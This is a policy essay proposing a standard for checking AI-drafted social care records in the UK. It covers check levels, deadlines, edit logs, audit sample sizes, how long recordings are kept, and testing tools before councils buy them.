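Clinics, mostly in the US, employed human scribes before ambient AI scribes existed, and still do. These scribes sit in on consultations and write the note while the doctor talks to the patient. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, treats the doctor's signature as confirmation that the note adequately documents the care, and does not require the scribe to sign.

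The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, was stricter in its 2012 guidance on scribes. Doctors had to sign, date and time each entry themselves. They had to do this before they and the scribe left the patient care area, because other staff might use the note to make decisions.

This rule covers when to check, which most UK care rules leave out. A doctor who reads the note in the corridor still remembers which knee hurt and can ask the scribe. Human scribes can save time even with such rules. In a randomised trial in Australian emergency departments (Walker and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2019), doctors with scribes saw about 16% more patients an hour. But that figure measures productivity and does not show how many errors the doctors caught when they signed.

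A human scribe can notice that a patient winced, or ask whether the doctor said "fifteen" or "fifty", but an AI tool doing the same job can't. The social worker therefore has more to add to an AI draft than a doctor has to add to a scribe's note, and as much reason to add it straight away. A worker with four other visits that day could do this only if the employer left time between visits.

### What would work for a care record

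The table compares these rules on the five parts of a verification standard, with a dash where they do not address a part.

| Document | Who checks? | What do they check? | Against which reference? | How thoroughly? | With what proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted legal research | The lawyer relying on it | Its accuracy | Official databases and law reports | – | Usually none, but *Elden* required full judgments and a signed statement |
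| Witness statement, as proposed | The witness | Whether AI generated or influenced the substance | – | – | A declaration |
| California police report | The officer | The contents and facts of the report | – | – | Signature, first draft and audit trail |
| Medical transcription | A second person | A sample of documents | The dictation | Full comparison, with errors weighted by severity | A score |
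| Human scribe's note | The doctor | The note | In practice, memory | – | Signature, with date and time under the 2012 guidance |

Only medical transcription has an answer in every column, and its check requires keeping the audio and paying a second person to listen to it. Social care could not check every record this way, but councils could check a sample if they selected it before the recordings expired.

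The rule from *Ayinde* fits a smaller part of the care record, because a conversation, unlike a legal citation, can't be looked up unless it was recorded. Still, other records can confirm some of what the 82-year-old man said. His prescription will show whether he takes 15 mg or 50, and his GP's records should show when he went to hospital. A worker can check facts like these properly months after the visit, and more reliably than from the audio, since the man may have got the dose wrong.

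Checking the rest of the conversation requires a reference that someone has deliberately kept. Police agencies have a reason to keep recordings, because a trial may depend on them. A recording of a man describing how he washes is harder to justify keeping for years, particularly if he agreed to be recorded on the understanding that the council would delete it. Keeping the AI's first draft would be less intrusive and would show what the worker changed, but not what the software misheard.

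Legal checks also benefit from an opposing lawyer, whose job is to find mistakes. That lawyer has the same documents, enough time and a client who wants the other side to be wrong. Care records rarely have such a reader, because the people they describe seldom see them. Unless a case reaches court, a second person who compares a sample of records with the audio may be the only one looking for errors.

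## What would a workable standard contain?

No organisation has published a full standard for verifying AI-drafted care records, but most parts of one already exist as a researcher's recommendation, another profession's rule or one council's practice. In social work, the Ada Lovelace Institute has made the broadest proposals. According to CASCAIDr, it wants guidance on acceptable use of AI in statutory processes, with accountability that extends beyond the individual worker.

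The standard below combines these parts, and the right-hand column of the table shows what it adds. Its deadlines, minutes and sample sizes are starting points for a trial, and nobody has shown that they work.

| Part | Closest existing proposal or practice | What the synthesis adds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth set by the stakes | McLaughlin and colleagues ask for more scrutiny of higher-risk uses | Three levels of check |
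| Named items always checked | Lawyers look up every citation | A list for care records |
| A deadline for checking | The Joint Commission's 2012 guidance on human scribes | The next working day, or the same day for safeguarding |
| Protected checking time | Parker | Minutes for each document |
| Analysis by the practitioner | Some social workers already write their own reports | A rule for assessments, with dictation allowed |
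| A log of edits and approval | California's law on police reports | A note of what the worker checked against |
| Training | The Ada Lovelace Institute | Practice on drafts with planted errors |
| Sampled audits | Medical transcription | Random selection before the audio expires |
| Tests before purchase | The Ada Lovelace Institute wants shared evaluation standards | A pass mark for consequential errors |
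| Correction by the person described | Carers surveyed by Meers and colleagues | A reply date before the audio expires |

### How closely to check

A workable standard would require more checking where an error could do more harm. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in Social Care* (2025) lists activity schedules, care plans and meeting notes as documents that generative AI helps to produce. A wrong time for a singing group is a nuisance, but a wrong instruction about swallowing could kill someone, so using the same check for both would waste time on the first or neglect the second.

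A light check would suit supervision notes and routine calls. The worker would read the draft once against notes or memory and look up the important details. For a Care Act assessment, they would also read the whole transcript, which takes about 22 minutes for a 35-minute conversation. Safeguarding, mental capacity and court documents would need a full check against the recording and a second reader.

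Guidance for expert witnesses from the Academy of Experts, a professional body, treats using AI to write the substance of a report as high risk and using it to summarise information as low risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Social care shouldn't treat summarising as low risk, because an expert can usually go back to the documents behind a summary, while a social worker may soon lose access to the recording.

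A worker can't always tell in advance how much is at stake. A call about a cancelled visit may contain the first hint that someone is taking an 82-year-old man's money. The type of document should therefore set only the minimum check, and any sign of serious risk should raise the check by one level.

At every level, the worker would check names, medication, direct quotations, consent, decisions and statements about risk against the audio, or against the transcript if there is no audio. One wrong word in any of these can change what happens to a person. The list would cover both the invented report of suicidal thoughts and the missing "as needed" in the oxycodone prescription.

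Consent needs particular care. People Lacey consulted repeatedly raised concerns about consent, its legal basis and whether a person has the capacity to give it. A person may also change their mind during a conversation, and one carer surveyed by Meers and colleagues asked whether the software would notice or would "just take the first answer". A worker checking whether the man accepted home care should therefore find the last time he discussed it.

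The worker should look for these items in the transcript before looking in the draft, so they notice any omissions. Replaying each one might take 30 seconds to a minute. Workers may start to ignore everything that isn't on the list, so they should still read the full draft, and auditors should look for other errors too.

### When to check, and who provides the time

The worker would check an ordinary draft by the end of the next working day and a safeguarding draft on the same day, before their memory fades. No study in social care has compared these deadlines with longer ones, so a council could reasonably start with different limits and record how they affect errors.

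A fixed deadline could delay urgent information if a worker goes straight from one emergency to another. In that case, they should write the urgent facts into the record by hand and leave the AI draft out until they have checked it.

Deadlines are only fair if the employer provides the time to meet them. Parker wants councils to protect time for review and argues that any calculation of costs and benefits should include it. A council could protect this time by adding the expected checking minutes to each case when it allocates work. McLaughlin and colleagues want employers to involve trade unions early when introducing new technology, which would give staff a chance to challenge unrealistic time allowances.

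Protected time for checking reduces the savings that justified buying the tool. But if checking is necessary and caseloads don't allow time for it, workers do it in the evening or skip it.

### A call note and a child protection assessment

Suppose the man's daughter calls to move the next visit and, during the ten-minute conversation, mentions that his GP has changed one of his tablets. The tool drafts a 150-word note. A light check would take about five minutes.

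| Step for the call note | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Write down the new date, the tablet and anything worrying before opening the draft | 1 |
| Read the draft against those notes | 1 |
| Find the date and tablet in the transcript and replay both passages | 2 |
| Correct, approve and log the note | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** |

If the daughter also says that he left the gas on overnight, five minutes is no longer enough. The worker should read the full transcript, which adds about six minutes, and decide what to do about the risk.

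Suppose a child protection worker spends an hour assessing a family after a teacher reports a bruise. Reading the 9,000-word transcript would take 38 minutes, and replaying a dozen important passages might take another 12. In the same 50 minutes, the worker could play the whole recording at one and a half times normal speed, with ten minutes left for pauses. Listening with the transcript open is the better choice, because it can reveal wrongly transcribed words anywhere in the conversation.

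| Step for the child protection assessment | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Write down key facts and anything the microphone missed, on the day of the visit | 10 |
| Play the recording with the transcript open, marking the named items | 50 |
| Compare the draft with the marked transcript and notes, looking for additions and omissions | 20 |
| Correct, approve and log the draft | 10 |
| Go through the factual account with the family, where this is safe | 15 |
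| A supervisor compares the risk statements and analysis with the evidence | 15 |
| **Total** | **120** |

This excludes the time the worker needs to write the analysis. It also covers only one conversation, but a real assessment may draw on several, along with school and health records. If people shouted over one another, the worker would have to play parts at normal speed.

If the tool saved as much time on this assessment as Swindon reported for adult assessments, 2.5 hours, then two hours of checking would reduce the saving to half an hour. The saving could be larger if Swindon's write-up time already included some checking. A council might still want the tool because workers can watch a child's face instead of taking notes, but it shouldn't promise that the team can take on many more cases.

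### The practitioner's own analysis

The worker would write the part of an assessment that explains what the facts mean and what should happen next. The judge in *Cornwall* similarly distinguished transcription from analysis. Writing the analysis also preserves some of the thinking that Reece fears social workers will lose.

Typing is an obstacle for some staff. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that Swindon's tool particularly helped colleagues with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English. CASCAIDr says neurodivergent and disabled workers can find such tools transformative. All these staff should be free to dictate the analysis and have software correct the spelling, since the rule is meant to make the worker reason through the case.

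A worker could still read the AI's conclusion and rephrase it. Councils can make this less likely by removing the analysis section from the AI template, so that the worker starts with an empty box. The rule should not cover routine notes that contain no analysis.

### Logs and training

The log would record the tool and its version, the template, the time of approval, the source the worker checked the draft against, and the changes they made. It should be mostly automatic. The worker would enter only the source and any named item they could not confirm.

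Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) advises healthcare providers to consider whether they could reconstruct an AI tool's role months or years after an event, including which version was in use and how it influenced decisions. A social care inquiry might need the same information. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-generated care records to be clearly identifiable, for example by watermarks, so that later readers know to ask how they were checked.

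A log can't prove that anyone read the draft carefully, and keeping the first draft risks preserving its errors. If that draft falsely mentions suicidal thoughts, the council would still hold the statement after removing it from the final record. One compromise is to keep the technical details for as long as the record, but store the first draft separately and delete it after a year unless there is a dispute.

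Training should cover the errors these tools make in records. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends teaching social workers and managers about hallucinations, bias, language and consent, not just general digital skills. Workers appear to want this kind of help. In a survey of 1,179 US social workers by the Moritz Center for Societal Impact, two-thirds said the profession's most pressing need with AI was ethical guidelines, stronger client protections and more training.

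Dumfries and Galloway made training compulsory but let staff decide whether to use the tool. Two hours of training for its 1,100 staff would take 2,200 working hours, so a council with less money could train people when they first ask for access. Lessons alone may achieve little, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed flawed advice. Practising on records of invented visits with planted errors would show each worker what they tend to miss.

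### What carers think of AI notes

Meers and colleagues tested whether checking an AI summary affects how fair people think an assessment is. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed 1,102 responses. Each carer read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. In one version, the social worker typed notes. In another, AI summarised a recording, and the worker checked the summary for accuracy and corrected it where necessary. In the third, the worker used the AI summary without checking it.

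The carers rated the process on nine measures of fairness. The table gives average scores, from 1 to 5, for five of them.

| Measure | Typed notes | AI summary, reviewed | AI summary, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Alex had enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
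| Collected only the minimum information | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |

The unreviewed summary scored significantly lower than both the reviewed summary and the typed notes on eight of the nine measures. The reviewed summary and typed notes did not differ significantly on six measures. Typed notes scored higher on the other three: privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information.

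These results support human review, but they don't show how much review the public would accept. The carers were told that the worker had made sure the summary was accurate, which a two-minute skim can't ensure. They also thought the reviewed version respected privacy more, even though the worker recorded the same conversation in both AI versions, which suggests that general approval influenced their answers. The sample was not representative, and only 10% had been through a needs assessment themselves, though about half cared for someone who had.

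In their written comments, even the most enthusiastic carers wanted human oversight. Others accepted the tools if a human made the decision, the person consented, and they could see and correct the summary. Some opposed any use in care assessments because software would miss emotion and tone.

### Letting the person correct the record

The council would send the factual part of the record to the person within a week and give them two weeks to reply. People can already ask for corrections under data protection law, but most won't know about an error unless they see the text. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes patients telling their local Healthwatch, a service that represents people who use health and care, that they were worried scribes were putting errors in their records. The organisation then commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults,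 which found that people preferred doctors to ask for consent before using a scribe.

The person was present and has a strong interest in the result, so they may notice an omission that both the software and the worker missed. The 82-year-old man would know at once that he can't manage the stairs. If he finds reading difficult, someone could go through a short note with him by phone in about five minutes.

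This step could be dangerous in safeguarding cases. A violent partner might read the letter, or a parent might put pressure on a child who had described being hit. Workers must be able to withhold the account or speak to the person alone. The person would propose corrections instead of editing the file, and if the worker disagreed, the record would show both versions.

### How long to keep the recording

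UK data protection law requires councils to keep personal data accurate, but also to collect no more than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A recording helps with accuracy, but it also contains much that the council doesn't need, such as a daughter's remarks about her marriage or a neighbour's voice in the hall.

If the council deletes the recording as soon as the worker approves the draft, nobody can audit the worker's check, and the person has no independent evidence to support a correction. Keeping every recording for years may let a court hear exactly what someone said, but people may speak less freely or refuse to be recorded. CASCAIDr reports that many social workers already prefer to use AI in meetings with other professionals because of concerns about trust, mental health and people's past experiences of police recording them.

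Keeping recordings for 30 days after the conversation would leave time for the worker's check and the person's reply. The council would choose its audit sample every week and keep those recordings until the auditor finished. It would also pause deletion if somebody disputed the record or a court might need the recording. It would delete all other audio on day 30, and the worker would explain this before recording.

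Thirty days is a compromise. It won't help an adult who asks for their childhood file 20 years later, or a person who learns of an error on day 31. The council could keep short clips of the most important statements for longer, but clips are a poor way to find omissions, because a worker who missed a disclosure wouldn't have saved a clip of it.

### How many records to audit

An audit means that somebody other than the author compares the approved record with the recording. If a share *p* of all records contain a consequential error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* records is

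(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a council wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its records contain a consequential error. It must check enough records that, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no such error would be at most 5%. This requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), which is just over 298. The council therefore needs to check about 300 records and find no consequential errors.

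The next table shows what smaller clean samples would establish, using the 28-minute average from Kent's pilot for the listening time.

| Records audited, all clean | The council can be 95% confident the rate is below | Listening time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 14 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 28 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 47 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 140 hours |

A clean sample of 300 is hard to achieve. A council with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, would have only a 22% chance of finding no errors. If it found one, it would need about 475 records in total, with no further errors, to reach the same conclusion. A clean sample of 300 is also enough only if auditors find every consequential error. If they miss one in five, the council needs about 375 clean records.

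A small council may not be able to do this. Ten workers who each record two conversations a week would produce 920 records over a 46-week year. With so few records, the council would need a clean sample of only about 240, but that is still over a quarter of the records its workers approve. Just listening to the recordings would take 112 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time.

Five small councils could share the work by auditing 60 records each. If they produced similar numbers of records and all 300 were clean, they could be confident that the average error rate across the group was below 1%, although an individual council might still exceed that limit. A council with a 5% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of finding no errors in its 60 records, so the audit would probably detect a rate that high. The councils would have to agree on which errors count as consequential.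 They could also audit each other's records, since auditors might be more willing to report mistakes made at another council than mistakes made by their own colleagues.

A council that can manage only 30 audits a year should still do them. They won't support a claim about a 1% error rate, but they may reveal that a template keeps dropping carers' needs or that nobody replays the audio to check medication names. The council should pick records at random after approval, since workers will check more carefully if they know which ones an auditor will read. It could also audit extra child protection records, as long as it reports those results separately.

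Inspectors could use the results too. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* calls the care regulator's AI principles a "high-level illustration" of what it expects from providers. An error rate with a sample size would give inspectors something more specific to examine.

### Testing tools before buying them

Parker writes that councils have no detailed information on how different tools compare for accuracy or bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. According to Social Work Today, the institute wants councils to define the outcomes they expect before they buy. A council that defines success only as hours saved will probably choose the fastest tool, even if its drafts need more correction.

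A minimum test would use the same acted conversations for every vendor, with regional accents, impaired speech and people talking over one another. The buyer, not the vendor, would run the software several times, so that vendors could not select their best result as they could in Ontario. Assessors would count consequential errors and omissions, and a tool that exceeded the limit would fail even if it scored well on price. The test should also include pairs of conversations that differ only in the person's gender, following Rickman's method.

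The buyer should also check whether the tool marks unclear words and lets the user replay them. The contract could require the vendor to announce model changes so that the council can repeat the tests. McLaughlin and colleagues tell organisations to consider contractual liability with suppliers. Contract negotiations are the best time to settle who pays if a known fault causes harm.

Few small councils could do all this, and it would be wasteful for 150 councils to test the same product. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a What Works Centre that would run or commission independent evaluations and set shared standards for them. Britain already has What Works centres in fields such as education and policing. A new one could keep a common set of test recordings, publish results for each version of a tool and combine councils' audits.

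A national centre would take time to set up, and vendors might tune their software to its recordings. To limit this, the centre could keep some recordings secret and replace them regularly. Local audits would still be necessary, because a good test result would not show that a tool works with a particular council's templates and accents. The public may also want a say. Polling by Nesta, a British innovation charity that has run a pilot on public views of Magic Notes, found that 77% of UK adults thought it important or essential to consult the public before introducing an AI tool in social care.

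### The case against a detailed standard

A serious objection is that workers would tick the boxes without doing the checks. Someone under pressure can easily tick "checked against transcript", and the expert in *Cornwall* said they had verified everything in one report but left Copilot's remarks in two later ones. A detailed log could even protect careless workers by giving them neat paperwork. The best answer is to audit records against the recording, because the auditor can ignore the boxes and look for errors.

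Detailed rules could also use up the time the tools save, which is what makes them worth having. Bruff said at the CELCIS webinar that some social workers had told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers they were working close to nine-to-five hours for the first time in years. If checking meant they had to work evenings again, some might leave, and the people they support would lose a worker who knows them.

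Requiring checks only for AI drafts would also hold them to a stricter standard than handwritten notes, which nobody audits against a recording because there isn't one. Parker accepts that AI tools may produce notes as good as or better than those of a stretched social worker. If checking an AI draft takes two hours and a handwritten note needs no formal check, workers may return to handwriting and produce worse records. This is a strong reason to keep the light check short, but a weaker argument against a full check of child protection assessments, where a false statement could help to separate a family.

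A standard could become outdated quickly. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, issued rules on AI in evidence in September 2024 and rewrote them twice in 2026. Haycock (2026) explains in *AI In Planning Casework* that the first version required people to name the tool and label AI content in the document. The February rewrite replaced the labels with a short statement. The September rewrite dropped the requirement to name the tool but required people to say what checks they had made. A social care standard should likewise focus on what to check and include very little about software features.

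Checking rules may also encourage workers to write too much. Research in Practice reports that the Department for Education made case recording a priority for its workload project because over-recording takes up more of social workers' time than necessary. If auditors penalise every omission, workers will leave remarks about the weather and football in the note. Auditors should therefore count irrelevant material as a fault too.

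The best alternative to detailed rules is to improve the tools. In the earlier illustration, 20 of every 1,000 approved drafts contained a consequential error. If a better tool reduced the share of faulty drafts from 5% to 1% and workers still caught 60% of the errors, only four of every 1,000 would contain one. To get the same result with the original tool, workers would have to catch 92% of errors, far more than the doctors in the experiments caught. One improvement by a vendor can also reach hundreds of organisations without taking up more of anyone's time.

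This argument justifies spending more on procurement than councils do now. But a council can't know that a tool's error rate is 1% unless someone defines a consequential error and compares drafts with recordings. Even a more accurate tool won't record the bruise or the empty fridge, and workers may read its drafts less carefully. Parker warns that one high-profile error could make the sector abandon the technology, so its supporters also have a reason to want evidence that the checks work.

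A council with little money should start with the checks on named items, a small random audit and a joint purchasing test with its neighbours. These would cost much less than checking every document in full, and the audit results would show where longer checks are worth the time.
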